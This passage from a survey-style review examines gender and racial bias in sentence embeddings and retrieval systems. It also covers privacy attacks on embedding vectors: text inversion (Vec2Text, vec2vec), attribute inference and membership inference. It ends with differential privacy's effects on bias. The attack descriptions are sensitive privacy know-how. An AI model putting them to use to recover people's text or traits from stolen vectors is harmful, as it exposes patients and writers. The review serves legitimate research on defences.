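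| E5-Large, distilled | 0.585 | 0.0066* | 0.0025 | 0.0073* |

The three versions of E5-Base give the fairest comparison because they share a starting point. Yadav did not test an untuned E5-Large. On the biographies, binary fine-tuning lowered the cosine by 0.012, which could easily be chance (p = 0.218). Distillation lowered it by 0.177, with a drop in all 28 occupations. Yadav concludes that distillation increases bias and that engineers can therefore use the choice of training method to control it.

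An earlier version of the analysis compared two models by pooling every cosine between a man's and a woman's biography, up to 290 million in a single occupation, and mistakenly treated each as a separate observation. The test returned a p-value close to zero for a difference of only 0.0046. The cosines are not independent, because a thousand men and a thousand women give a million pairs from only 2,000 biographies, and one oddly written biography affects a thousand pairs. Yadav's corrected test gives each model one score per occupation and compares the 28 pairs of scores. The audit gets error margins for a single occupation by redrawing whole biographies at random and recomputing the average each time.

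The second difficulty is with the cosine itself, and better statistics can't fix it. The vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) differ in the same way, but their cosine is 0 because their shared first component is smaller. Many encoders give all their vectors a large shared component, and training can change its size without changing how the vectors for men and women differ. Yadav therefore subtracted the average vector from every embedding and repeated the comparison. The gap between the distilled and original models became unstable, and it changed sign under some adjustments of this kind.

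The measure also has no control. If distillation spreads all biographies apart, the cosine between two men's biographies will fall too, and the lower cosine between men's and women's biographies would not be a sign of bias. A more careful test would compare opposite-sex pairs with same-sex pairs, both before and after centring. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) takes a related precaution for sentence vectors made from large language models, using relative instead of absolute similarities and comparing each model with a reference model.

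Yadav accepts that the biographies alone do not settle the matter and relies on their agreement with StereoSet, but that agreement is partial. The distilled E5-Base favours stereotypes about professions, with a p-value of 0.0004, which remains significant after correcting for the audit's 24 tests. But the original model's significant racial bias disappeared after distillation, and the binary model has a larger gender score than the distilled one, although that score is too uncertain to be significant. The StereoSet tests also compare each model's score with zero, not with the score of the model it came from. The audit is reasonable evidence that the distilled E5-Base encodes stereotypes about jobs, but much weaker evidence that distillation in general makes embeddings more biased.

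### Bias in search results

Yadav measured vectors and no actual rankings. Two other recent studies looked at what happens when a system uses embeddings to find documents.

Earlier work had found that retrieval models often score the male version of a document above otherwise identical female and neutral versions. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*, Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026) looked for where in the model this difference arises. They used 118 search queries for which gender should make no difference, each with documents in all three versions. They ran a model on two versions, copied internal values from one run into the other, and checked how much of the gap in scores carried over. In all five models they tested, the difference was already present in the input vectors of the gendered words, before the first layer. A few components in the late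 layers then passed it on, and most of these also helped match the words of the query to those of the document.

This overlap complicates measurement as well as repair. For the query "when is a partner too tall?", a neutral document containing *partner* scores higher than one containing *boyfriend* or *girlfriend*, only because it repeats a word from the query. Testers who swap gendered words may mistake word matching for bias unless they check that none of the replacements appears in the query.

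Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, studied systems that fetch a document and pass it to a language model. They asked questions that either a man or a woman could answer, such as who is famous for breaking several athletic records. They scored each retrieved document 1 if it was about a woman and −1 if it was about a man, and used the average as the measure of the embedder's bias. GTE-base, a widely used embedder, scored −0.25. Six language models, answering without documents, scored between −0.51 and −0.67.

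The team then fine-tuned 120 embedders with different degrees of bias and connected a selection of them to the language models. The bias of the whole system followed a straight line:

system bias = s × embedder bias + language model bias + noise

The sensitivity s, which measures how strongly the retrieved document influences the answer, was higher for gender than for political leaning. If a language model has a bias of −0.52 and s is 0.8, the system's total bias is zero only if the embedder has a bias of +0.65, which strongly favours women. In most of the experiments, the best embedder leaned the opposite way from the language model, and a neutral one left the system biased. Measuring the bias of one component, however accurately, is therefore not enough to tell whether the whole system is fair.

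Names, like gender, can distort a search. *What is in a name?* (2025) found that embedding models, including OpenAI's text-embedding-3, can score two stories as more similar when they share characters' names than when they share a plot. A job search built on such embeddings might be affected by an applicant's name in ways that no list of stereotypes would cover.

### Do biased vectors lead to biased decisions?

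Much research on embeddings assumes that a lower WEAT score means a fairer application. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested this assumption on hundreds of models. They trained word2vec and fastText embeddings, made them more or less biased, measured each version with WEAT, and built applications on them. One application worked out whom a pronoun refers to, and they compared its accuracy between sentences that follow job stereotypes and sentences that defy them. Others detected hate speech in English and Spanish tweets, and they compared accuracy across target groups.

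WEAT was not a good guide to bias in the applications. The two rose and fell together consistently only for pronouns with word2vec, where the correlation was moderate. With fastText the correlation disappeared, and for hate speech the team found no pattern that held across conditions. The unmodified embeddings also gave contradictory results. Precision (the share of flagged tweets that were actually hateful) was ten points higher for hate speech against men than against women with fastText, but four points lower with word2vec.

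A likely reason is that an application trained on embeddings learns its own weights for the numbers in each vector. These weights can remove the effect of a gender difference that WEAT detects or amplify one that WEAT misses. The application also learns biases from its own training examples.

A weakness of the study is that WEAT's standard word lists measure whether men are closer to mathematics and women to the arts, while the pronoun test concerns physicians and secretaries. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, repeated the study with word lists drawn from each application's own test data. The correlations were then moderate to high for pronouns but still weak or absent for hate speech.

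Later work on language models is similarly divided. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) examined a measure of internal bias that had correlated strongly with bias in an application when both were measured on the same dataset. When the internal measure used a different dataset, it explained only 2.5% of the variation in the application's bias. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) used the same measure for the original model and for the task, found that biases do carry over, and attributes some of the earlier negative results to mismatched measures. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) adds that the first studies used static embeddings and tasks such as pronoun resolution, which are very unlike the decisions people now use language models to make.

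But even when a test closely matches a task, bias on the test doesn't guarantee bias in the task. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) asked eight language models to guess social status from Chilean surnames, then to score applicants for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid who differed only in surname. On a 100-point scale for high status, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored elite surnames 62 points above common ones, but its scores for the applicants hardly differed. Across the eight models, the correlation between the strength of the association and the effect on decisions was only 0.20, although eight models are too few for a precise estimate.

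These models answered prompts, and they could ignore the associations they had learned for a surname. A search engine that ranks documents by cosine similarity can't, which helps explain why Kim and colleagues found such a regular relation when they measured bias on the retrieved documents. A classifier trained on embeddings falls between these two cases, and its behaviour is hard to predict from the vectors alone.

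The safest course is to test the application itself. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) give an example in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*. They used 24,000 synthetic CVs with known unbiased suitability scores, and trained a scoring program on scores biased by gender, as past hiring data often is. They then took the 100 best candidates by unbiased score and calculated what share of the men and what share of the women among them appeared in the program's own top 100. The gap between the two shares measures the harm directly. Real employers have no unbiased scores, so such tests usually need synthetic data or careful human judgements.

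### How word lists sway the results

The choice of words can change the result of a test that measures the vectors themselves. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that an existing Spanish version of WEAT was almost unusable. Nearly all its nouns for both science and the arts, such as *ciencia* and *novela*, are grammatically feminine, and embeddings place words of the same grammatical gender close together. The team replaced many of them with adjectives that have both a masculine and a feminine form. Klein and colleagues recount that in German, feminine job titles lie closer to words for women in every occupation, including those with equal numbers of men and women, so a test designed for English would count an effect of grammar as prejudice. They also note that some CrowS-Pairs items could not be translated because the stereotypes exist only in the United States.

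Word lists can mislead in English as well. A common way to measure gender bias in search results is to count male and female words in each document. Mousavian, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Rankings*, cite a passage about a boy whom "his mother" brought to a clinic because "her sons's hair" was hard to manage. The counts balance, so the passage is classed as neutral even though its subject is male. Labels from a large language model matched human judgements more closely than the counts did. But such a model may have its own stereotypes, so a tester who relies on it should check a sample by hand.

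A careful tester draws word lists from text the application will handle, repeats the test with several lists, and reports how much the results vary. If the direction of the measured bias changes from one reasonable list to another, the test has not established a bias in either direction.

### Why a weak model looks neutral

Nadeem and colleagues point out that a program choosing at random would get a perfectly neutral stereotype score of 50%. Among real models, the score rose with language ability. On the test items, RoBERTa-base had a nearly neutral stereotype score of 50.5%, but it preferred the meaningful word to the nonsense one only 68.2% of the time. GPT-2 large preferred the meaningful word 88.3% of the time and had a stereotype score of 60.1%. CrowS-Pairs found a similar pattern, with BERT the least biased of the three models but also the worst at most other language tasks.

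Damaging a model with added noise or careless retraining can also push its stereotype score towards 50%, as a real reduction in bias would.

Nadeem and colleagues tried to solve the problem by combining the two numbers into one:

combined score = language modelling score × min(stereotype score, 100 − stereotype score) / 50

An ideal model scores 100, and a model that always chooses the stereotype scores 0. A random model scores 50 × 50 / 50 = 50. A model that never chooses the nonsense option but picks the stereotype three times out of four also scores 100 × 25 / 50 = 50. Because two very different models can get the same score, it is better to report separately how often a model avoids nonsense and how often it picks the stereotype.

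Another safeguard is to include an association that any competent model should have. In the single-word version of their test, May and colleagues found no significant link between flowers and pleasantness in ELMo, GPT or BERT. If a test can't detect that link, its failure to find racial bias in the same model is very weak evidence that the model is unbiased. Even when a model passes this check, a result that isn't statistically significant may only reflect too little data. Abdullah X addressed this by deciding in advance that a difference under 0.10 standard deviations was too small to matter, then testing whether each model's effect was reliably within that limit. It was for five of the eight models. For two others the margin of error was too wide to tell, and the last was close to the limit.

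## What do embeddings reveal about the people behind the text?

Someone who obtains a sentence embedding can often recover much of the text it represents, and sometimes infer facts about the writer that aren't stated in the text. A trained embedding model can also reveal whether a particular text was in its training data.

### Why organizations share vectors instead of text

A hospital that wants to search its notes by meaning has to store many vectors and compare them quickly. Many organizations rent a cloud database for this. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which the owner of the text computes the vectors and sends only those to the database company. For each search, the company returns the index number of the matching document, and the owner looks up the document in its own files. Phone apps can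 similarly compute vectors on the phone and send them to a service without the messages.

Elaasar and Lopes (2026) warn in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* that an organization might keep only embedding vectors to comply with a policy of storing less data, and still hold text that others can recover. The vectors look private because a row of 768 numbers means nothing to a human reader.

Embeddings are vulnerable because most organizations use one of a few well-known encoders, and anyone can run their own text through them. A thief with a stolen vector can guess the original text, embed the guess, and compute the cosine between the two vectors. If the cosine is exactly 1, the guess is almost certainly right, because different texts very rarely share a vector. Wrong guesses help too. Embeddings are useful for search because texts with similar meanings lie close together, and for the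 same reason a rising cosine means the thief's guesses are improving.

The attacker could be an employee of the database company or someone who has broken into it, according to Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*. What such a person needs depends on what they want to learn:

| Attack | What it reveals | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
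| Embedding inversion | The text, or much of it | Its vector, and usually access to the encoder |
| Attribute inference | A fact about the writer or subject, such as gender | The vector, the encoder, and some texts labelled with that fact |
| Membership inference | Whether a text was in the training data | The text itself and the trained model |

### Recovering the text

Song and Raghunathan (2020) made the first systematic study of all three attacks in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*. For inversion, they tried to recover the words of 100,000 sentences from books, ignoring word order, using only the sentences' vectors. Their attacks typically recovered between half and 70% of the words. In the best case, with an encoder called ALBERT, they recovered 72% of the words, and 77% of their guesses were correct. When the attacking program learned from Wikipedia instead of books, these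 figures fell by only one to three percentage points. An attacker therefore doesn't need private text of the same kind as the target.

Morris and colleagues later recovered whole sentences, with the words in order. Their program, Vec2Text, guesses a text from the vector, embeds the guess, uses the difference between the two vectors to correct it, and repeats. In one example, a sentence about the German artist Nabo Gass, the first guess had the right name and country but the wrong date and place of birth. The fourth guess matched the original exactly.

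They tested Vec2Text on Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), embedded with a freely available encoder, GTR-base. The first guess was almost never exactly right. After 50 rounds of correction, considering several candidate texts at once, the program had recovered 92% of the passages word for word.

Short passages are much easier to reconstruct exactly from their embeddings than long ones. Vec2Text exactly recovered 61% of passages of about 32 tokens from embeddings made with OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, but only 8% of passages of about 81 tokens. The longer reconstructions still contained most of the original words.

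Morris and colleagues also tried to reconstruct hospital notes, cut to 32 tokens, in which other researchers had replaced the deleted real names with invented ones. They recovered only 26% of the notes exactly, but 89% of the full names. The second figure matters more for privacy, because a reconstruction that garbles a few medical abbreviations can still identify the patient.

In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Langerak and colleagues (2025) repeated the main experiments using the original team's released models. They recovered 94% of the 32-token Wikipedia passages, compared with 92% originally, and 8.1% of the 81-token passages, compared with 8.0%. They didn't train new models, so their results confirm that the released models work as described, but not that training new ones with the published method would produce equally good models.

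Seputis and colleagues couldn't check the 61% figure because the original team had not released the model behind it. A model trained on texts of up to 128 tokens recovered only 4.8% of the same short passages, so an attacker does much better with a model trained for the right length. Results on unfamiliar kinds of text were also often worse than in the original study, especially for biomedical articles. Seputis and colleagues suspect that differences in model versions and sample sizes explain part of the gap.

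They then ran a harder test on real passwords from a 2015 leak. Passwords have little meaning for an encoder to capture, and nobody had trained the program on them. It still recovered 36% of the easy ones, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones. A second program, trained on Wikipedia passages, recovered none.

Elaasar and Lopes updated the evidence using two commercial encoders, from OpenAI and Mistral. They used texts of 60 to 80 characters, about one short sentence, and trained a version of Vec2Text for each encoder. The table shows the percentage of texts recovered exactly, ignoring differences in capitalization and spacing.

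| Kind of text | GTR-base | Mistral (mistral-embed) | OpenAI (text-embedding-3-small) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related prompts | 14.8 | 31.6 | 47.4 |
| General prompts | 11.1 | 18.5 | 24.5 |
| The general prompts, reworded | 8.1 | 12.6 | 19.8 |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0 | 9.9 | 14.4 |
| Computer code | 6.0 | 7.0 | 9.8 |

These rates are lower than 92%, but they don't show that encoders have become safer. The attack stopped after five corrections and followed only one candidate text, and GTR-base, the encoder behind the 92%, had the lowest rate of the three here. The table also doesn't prove that medical text is especially exposed. The health prompts were questions people might type into a chatbot, not patient records, and many may have begun with the same stock phrases, such as "What are the symptoms of". A program can guess such phrases with little help from the vector, and the study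 had no control to show how much it could guess without the vector.

An attacker can often learn what a text says from its embedding without recovering the exact words. In *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025) reconstruct text with a method that works on any encoder the attacker can query, without days of training for each one. They tested it on emails from Enron, the failed energy company. Given the embedding of an email congratulating a colleague on promotion to "MD", the method produced ungrammatical text that still included the congratulations, the promotion and the title. For every encoder they tested, a language model used as a judge found leaked information in more than 80% of the reconstructions. This was a lenient standard, because any information at all about the email counted as a leak.

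Zhang and colleagues conclude that sharing the vectors of confidential documents is equivalent to sharing the documents. This is a sensible rule for deciding whom to trust with vectors, but it overstates how much can be recovered from the vectors of long documents. Current methods recover the subject and many of the words, but seldom the full text.

### Keeping the encoder secret

All these attackers could query the encoder that made the vectors. Keeping the encoder secret may not protect a company, even though different encoders place the same text at completely different points. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated vectors from an unknown encoder into those of a known one without needing any text embedded by both.

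This works because the same texts come out as similar in most encoders, even though each encoder gives them different vectors. In the same way, you could match two maps of a country, drawn at different angles and without place names, by the pattern of towns alone. The team's program, vec2vec, learns a translation that meets three conditions: the translated vectors must look like real ones from the known encoder, translating there and back must return each vector to its starting point, and the translation must preserve the similarities between texts.

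To test it, the team translated the vector of a text and looked for the nearest among 8,192 vectors from the known encoder. For encoders built on different networks, the nearest vector belonged to the same text in 82% to 100% of cases, compared with about zero without translation. An existing inversion method extracted some information from the translated vectors of as many as 80% of emails for the best pairs of encoders, but this test used only 50 emails and again relied on a language model as judge.

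Medical records were harder to match, with rates between 1% and 60% for encoders built on different networks. The team also tried to name the diseases in a record by finding the ten closest of 2,673 disease descriptions. At least one was correct for 9% to 36% of the records, compared with 76% or more when they used a single known encoder. The attacker also needs many vectors. In one test, 50,000 from the unknown encoder were nearly as good as a million, but with 10,000 the matching rate was 1%. Keeping the encoder secret therefore still gives some protection to a small or specialized collection, but very little to a large collection of ordinary text. That protection may weaken, because *mini-vec2vec* (2025) uses simpler, linear transformations for the same kind of translation.

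### Inferring what the text does not say

Attribute inference uses ordinary machine learning for a harmful purpose. To infer gender, for example, an attacker embeds texts by writers whose gender is known, trains a classifier to predict gender from the vectors, and applies it to the stolen vectors. Song and Raghunathan showed that attribute inference can work with few examples. They tried to identify who had written a sentence, using 10 to 50 labelled sentences from each of several hundred authors. With the best encoders, their attack was 1.5 to 3 times as accurate as earlier methods of recognizing authors by their style.

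The encoders that leaked the most information were trained to give consecutive sentences similar vectors and unrelated sentences dissimilar ones. Consecutive sentences in a book nearly always have the same author, so any trace of an author's style helps the encoder tell which sentences belong together. The encoder learns to recognize authors, though it isn't explicitly trained to, because authorship correlates with context. Word2vec learns to associate *nurse* with *she* for the same reason.

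Other attributes can leak from systems not meant to publish vectors. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, studied a language model that summarizes hospital stays. Such a system may save the vectors it computes for search or monitoring, under looser rules than those for the notes. The team tested whether a classifier could predict a patient's recorded race, from five equally common categories, using two such vectors, the one for the last token of the input and the average over all its tokens. The input had no separate field for race, although the notes may have contained clues.

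After the team trained the model to hide race in the last-token vector, the classifier's accuracy on that vector was little better than the 20% expected by chance. Race remained much easier to predict from the average. A privacy test on one vector is therefore weak evidence about another from the same model. In *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks*, Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues (2026) found that some numbers within a single vector carry much more information about an attribute than others, which defences based on noise can exploit.

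### Detecting what a model was trained on

Membership inference concerns the people whose text was used for training, not those whose text someone later embeds. The fact that a document was in the training data can itself be sensitive, for example if all the data came from patients at one clinic.

Training pulls together words that occur together, so words from a passage in the training text should lie slightly closer than words from a similar passage that the model never saw. Song and Raghunathan trained word embeddings on half of a set of 150,000 Wikipedia articles, then used this closeness to guess which five-word passages came from that half. They measured success by the attacker's advantage:

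advantage = share of training passages correctly flagged − share of other passages wrongly flagged

An attacker's advantage is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. It was below 0.1 for passages centred on common words and about 0.3 for those centred on rare words. An attacker with an advantage of 0.3 might flag 60% of the training passages but also 30% of the others, so the evidence about any one passage is weak. For sentence embeddings, the advantage was below 0.1 for pairs of sentences, but combining the evidence from a whole book raised it to 0.3 when the book's wording was unusual. A person who contributed many unusual texts is therefore easier to detect than one who contributed a single ordinary sentence.

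### Are some people more exposed than others?

None of these studies compares recovery rates between men and women, ethnic groups or speakers of different dialects. An overall rate can hide such differences. If Vec2Text recovered 93% of names in one group and 70% in another that made up a sixth of the notes, the overall rate would still be 89%.

Morris and colleagues found that Vec2Text is generally better at recovering words that were frequent in its training data. In one note, it turned the surname *Arntson* into *Arpson*. Membership inference, by contrast, works best on rare words. If a minority's names seldom appear in training text, its members might therefore be somewhat harder to identify from a stolen vector but easier to detect in the training data. This is a guess from averages over words, and only a test that records people's groups could confirm it.

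### What leakage and bias have in common

Suppose a recruitment system embeds biographies and ranks them by their dot product with the vector q of a job advertisement. Let μ_w be the average vector of the women's biographies, μ_m that of the men's, and d = μ_w − μ_m the difference. Then

average score of women − average score of men = q · d

An attacker can use the same difference d to guess gender, by checking whether a biography's vector is closer to the women's average or the men's. In an invented example with two numbers per vector, μ_w = (0.6, 0.2) and μ_m = (0.6, −0.2), so d = (0, 0.4). An advertisement with q = (0.9, −0.1) gives women an average score of 0.52 and men 0.56. Changing the advertisement to q = (0.9, 0) makes both averages 0.54 but doesn't affect how well the attacker can guess gender.

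The leak therefore makes unequal treatment possible, depending on the advertisement. If d were zero, no advertisement could produce an average gap. Part of d may reflect real differences in experience, so a fair test compares men and women with similar qualifications. Deleting names and pronouns is unlikely to make d zero, since De-Arteaga and colleagues' classifier still made different errors for the two sexes after these were removed.

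Inversion and stereotyping have less in common. Inversion exposes one text. If the hospital deletes a patient's vector before anyone steals it, that patient's note is safe from inversion, but the encoder's stereotypes don't change. Similarly, a published table of word vectors may contain many stereotypes but no patient's vector to invert. Conversely, an encoder that placed *nurse* equally close to *he* and *she* could still give every note a distinct vector, and an attacker could still recover the notes.

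Attribute inference lies between the two, because it uses a pattern across many people to learn something about one of them. Song and Raghunathan point out that differential privacy in training counters membership inference but doesn't prevent attribute inference, which depends on patterns in the training data as a whole.

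## Does training under differential privacy remove bias?

Differential privacy limits what a model can learn from any one person's data. It leaves most stereotypes in place because thousands of people contributed to them. It can also keep the model from learning from the rarer sentences that contradict a stereotype. Researchers who tested private language models sometimes found less bias, sometimes more and sometimes no change. The results differ partly because some of the private models had learned little.

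### What noise does to a count

The effect is easiest to see in a table of word counts, the raw material of the simplest embeddings. Suppose *nurse* occurs near *she* 10,000 times in a text and near *he* 1,000 times, and each person contributed at most one occurrence to the whole table. Removing a person then changes one count by 1. A standard method, the Laplace mechanism, makes the counts private by adding a random number to each. These numbers centre on zero, and their average size is the scale b:

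b = largest change one person can make / ε

With ε = 0.1, b is 1 / 0.1 = 10. The noise exceeds t in either direction with probability e^(−t/10), so it stays between −30 and 30 about 95% of the time.

| True count | Where 95% of noisy counts fall | Chance of a noisy count of zero or less |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,970 to 10,030 | practically none |
| 1,000 | 970 to 1,030 | practically none |
| 5 | −25 to 35 | 30% |
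| 0 | −30 to 30 | 50% |

Before noise is added, *nurse* occurs ten times as often near *she* as near *he*. Even if the noise moves the two counts by 30 in opposite directions, the ratio stays between 9.7 and 10.3. An ε of 0.1 gives each writer strong protection but leaves the stereotype almost intact.

Now suppose *midwife* occurs near *he* only 5 times. A guarantee of ε = 0.1 for any one person implies ε = 0.5 for any five people, so any noisy count is at most e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times as likely with five true occurrences as with none. The published table is therefore very weak evidence that male midwives exist. If an engineer then deletes all counts below 30 as unreliable, the 500 occurrences of *midwife* near *she* remain and the five exceptions disappear.

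The result depends on how much each person wrote. If one person could contribute 100 occurrences, b would have to be 1,000, and the noise would exceed 1,000 in size 37% of the time. The count for *nurse* and *he* would then be unreliable too. The noise would obscure the stereotype, along with most of the table's information about less common words.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, ran a similar experiment on facts. They invented 25,000 possible statements, each combining a person, a food and a place, and declared 2,000 of them true. They counted the word pairs in 200 samples of true statements, added Laplace noise to the count for every possible pair, set negative counts to zero, and generated new statements from the resulting counts. Adding more noise produced more false statements. Noise gives a positive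 count to many pairs that never occurred, so it weakens real associations of every kind, including harmless ones.

### Private training with DP-SGD

Neural networks learn from gradients instead of counts. A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each adjustable number in the model, that shows how to change the model to reduce its error on an example. Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) alters ordinary training in two places. The program draws a random batch of b examples, computes the gradient gᵢ of each one separately, and shortens any gradient longer than a limit S:

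clipped gᵢ = gᵢ × min(1, S / |gᵢ|)

It then adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise with a standard deviation of σ to every entry, and takes a step of size η:

new model = old model − η × (Σ clipped gᵢ + noise) / b

Clipping limits how far one example can move the model, and the noise hides that movement. Each step uses some of the privacy budget, and the engineer adds up these amounts to get the final ε.

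*dpUGC* (2019) applies DP-SGD to the skip-gram version of word2vec. Each time *nurse* occurs near *her*, the gradient pulls their vectors together. Thousands of these pulls add up during training, while the noise that DP-SGD adds largely cancels out because it has no preferred direction. A pairing that occurs five times produces only five small pulls, which may be indistinguishable from noise.

### Why small groups lose accuracy

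Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, showed how DP-SGD affects rare examples. In their clearest experiment, a network learned to recognize handwritten digits from about 6,000 images each of most digits but only 500 of the digit 8.

| Training | Accuracy on 2 | Accuracy on 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 97% |
| DP-SGD, ε = 6.2 | 98% | 77% |

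The network reached 93% accuracy on the 8s with clipping alone or with noise alone, so most of the damage came from combining them. A batch of 256 images contained two or three 8s, compared with about 28 of each other digit. The network made larger errors on the 8s, so their gradients were longer and clipping shortened them more. Their remaining contribution was too small to stand out against the noise. Training for longer did not close the gap, and larger batches reduced it but at a higher ε.

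The team found similar losses in other tasks. A program that classified faces by gender, trained on 29,500 lighter-skinned and 500 darker-skinned faces, lost more accuracy on the darker-skinned ones under DP-SGD. A program that sorted tweets into positive and negative lost far more accuracy on tweets in African-American English, which made up 1,000 of its 61,000 examples. The tweet experiment was partly artificial. To help the private model learn at all, the researchers had added an emoji signalling both the sentiment and the dialect to 90% of the tweets. Group size was not the only factor. In a test on photographs of plants and animals, the private model still recognized reptiles well, although they were fairly rare.

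In *The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation*, Hansen, Neerkaje and colleagues (2022) also found wider gaps between groups across four tasks after ordinary private training. But when they used a training method that focuses on the groups with the worst results, differential privacy narrowed the gaps. They attribute this to regularization, in which clipping and noise stop a model from fitting its training examples too closely.

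These gaps are differences in accuracy, not stereotypes. Another of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiments is more relevant to association bias. They trained models to predict the next word in posts by 80,000 Reddit users, clipping and adding noise to each user's contribution. The private and ordinary models were both right about 18% of the time, but the private ones used a smaller vocabulary and favoured very common words. If *she* is the most common pronoun after a mention of a nurse, the same tendency would make the model produce *he* even less often. Whether this happens in practice depends on whether private training affects sentences that defy a stereotype as it affected the 8s.

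### A private model that hardly changed

In *Trade-Offs Between Fairness and Privacy in Language Modeling*, Matzken, Eger and Habernal (2023) asked whether training under differential privacy makes language models fairer. They used a medium-sized version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

The team fine-tuned copies of it on about 3.6 million sentences from free online books, one with ordinary training and another with DP-SGD. They also tried counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), which adds a copy of each passage with the gendered words swapped, so that the training text contains both "she is a nurse" and "he is a nurse".

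The table shows three measures of bias and two of language ability. The SEAT column gives the average effect size on the gender tests, and the StereoSet column the stereotype score. BEC-Pro is the percentage of sentence pairs, such as "This man is a carpenter" and "This woman is a carpenter", in which the model gives the male version a higher probability. Perplexity is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better.

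| Model | SEAT | StereoSet | BEC-Pro | Language modelling score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no further training | 0.1 | 66.2 | 43.7 | 91.65 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.2 | 66.5 | 59.1 | 91.77 | 17.8 |
| Fine-tuning with DP | 0.1 | 66.2 | 43.6 | 91.65 | 91.2 |
| Fine-tuning with CDA | 0.3 | 66.2 | 55.1 | 91.86 | 18.0 |
| Fine-tuning with CDA and DP | 0.1 | 66.1 | 43.7 | 91.71 | 34.4 |

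Matzken and colleagues conclude that DP had no effect or a negligible effect on bias. They argue that stereotypes are common in text and the model has already learned them, so stereotypes should not produce the large gradients that clipping reduces most. A simpler explanation may be that the private model had barely changed. All its bias scores are within 0.1 of the original GPT-2's, and its language modelling score is identical to two decimal places. Its perplexity was five times that of the ordinary fine-tuned model, so it had learned little from the books.

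The training settings support the same conclusion. DP-SGD needs a lot of memory, so the team trained only 393,000 parameters, about 0.1% of the model. They trained both copies with the same step size for three passes through the text, but updated the private copy after every 256 examples and the ordinary copy after every 16. The private copy therefore received only a sixteenth as many updates. The team acknowledges that DP might have had a larger effect if they had trained the whole model.

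The conclusion therefore depends on the comparison. Private training changed nothing relative to the original GPT-2, but relative to the ordinary fine-tuned copy it appears to have prevented a 15-point shift towards male sentences on BEC-Pro. That score is hard to interpret as a measure of stereotypes, because the test has equal numbers of male-dominated, female-dominated and balanced jobs. A model that followed every stereotype and split the balanced jobs evenly would score a neutral 50%.

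### Fine-tuning that increased bias

Srivastava, Mardziel and colleagues (2024) took the opposite view in *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning*. Sentences that defy stereotypes are rarer than sentences that follow them, so clipping and noise should weaken the influence of the rarer ones more, as they did for the 8s. The team fine-tuned DistilGPT-2, a smaller version of GPT-2, on Wikipedia articles, then had it complete 468 pairs of prompts that differed only in gender, such as "The woman should work as a" and "The man should work as a". Another program rated each completion's toxicity from 0 to 1.

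| Model | Male prompts | Female prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.074 | 0.092 | 0.018 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.019 | 0.035 | 0.016 |
| DP, ε = 3 | 0.068 | 0.120 | 0.052 |
| DP, ε = 10 | 0.052 | 0.131 | 0.079 |
| DP, ε = 20 | 0.081 | 0.167 | 0.087 |

The private models' gap was three to five times as large as the ordinary model's. A lack of learning alone can't explain this, because completions about women became more toxic than they were before any fine-tuning.

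Among the three private models, however, the gap was largest at ε = 20, where privacy is weakest and the noise smallest. This is strange, because if noise and clipping cause the bias, a model with less noise should be closer to the ordinary one. Across six measures of gender bias, Srivastava and colleagues did find that bias generally fell as ε rose, with some spikes that they attributed to the randomness of private training. The toxicity figures go against that trend, so chance may explain much of them.

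Another difficulty is that ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia made all the completions much less toxic, which limits how large the absolute gap between completions about women and men can be. Completions about women were 1.85 times as toxic as those about men after ordinary fine-tuning, 1.76 times at ε = 3, 2.5 times at ε = 10 and 2.1 times at ε = 20. By this ratio, private training increased the disparity only in the two models with weaker privacy.

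The results for race and religion on StereoSet look more like those for GPT-2. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia lowered the stereotype score slightly, from 60.2% to 57.3%. Private fine-tuning lowered it less, to 60.1%, 58.4% and 58.2% as ε rose from 3 to 20. Srivastava and colleagues describe this as an increase in bias, which is accurate relative to the ordinary fine-tuned model, but none of the private models scored above the model they started from.

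To explain the toxicity gap, the researchers compared gradients on text with many female words and text with many male words. The female text had larger gradients, and the difference was wider under DP, so clipping removed more of what the model could have learned from it. This supports the theory only indirectly, because the comparison was based on the gender of the words, not on whether the texts followed or defied a stereotype.

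### Adding swapped sentences to private training

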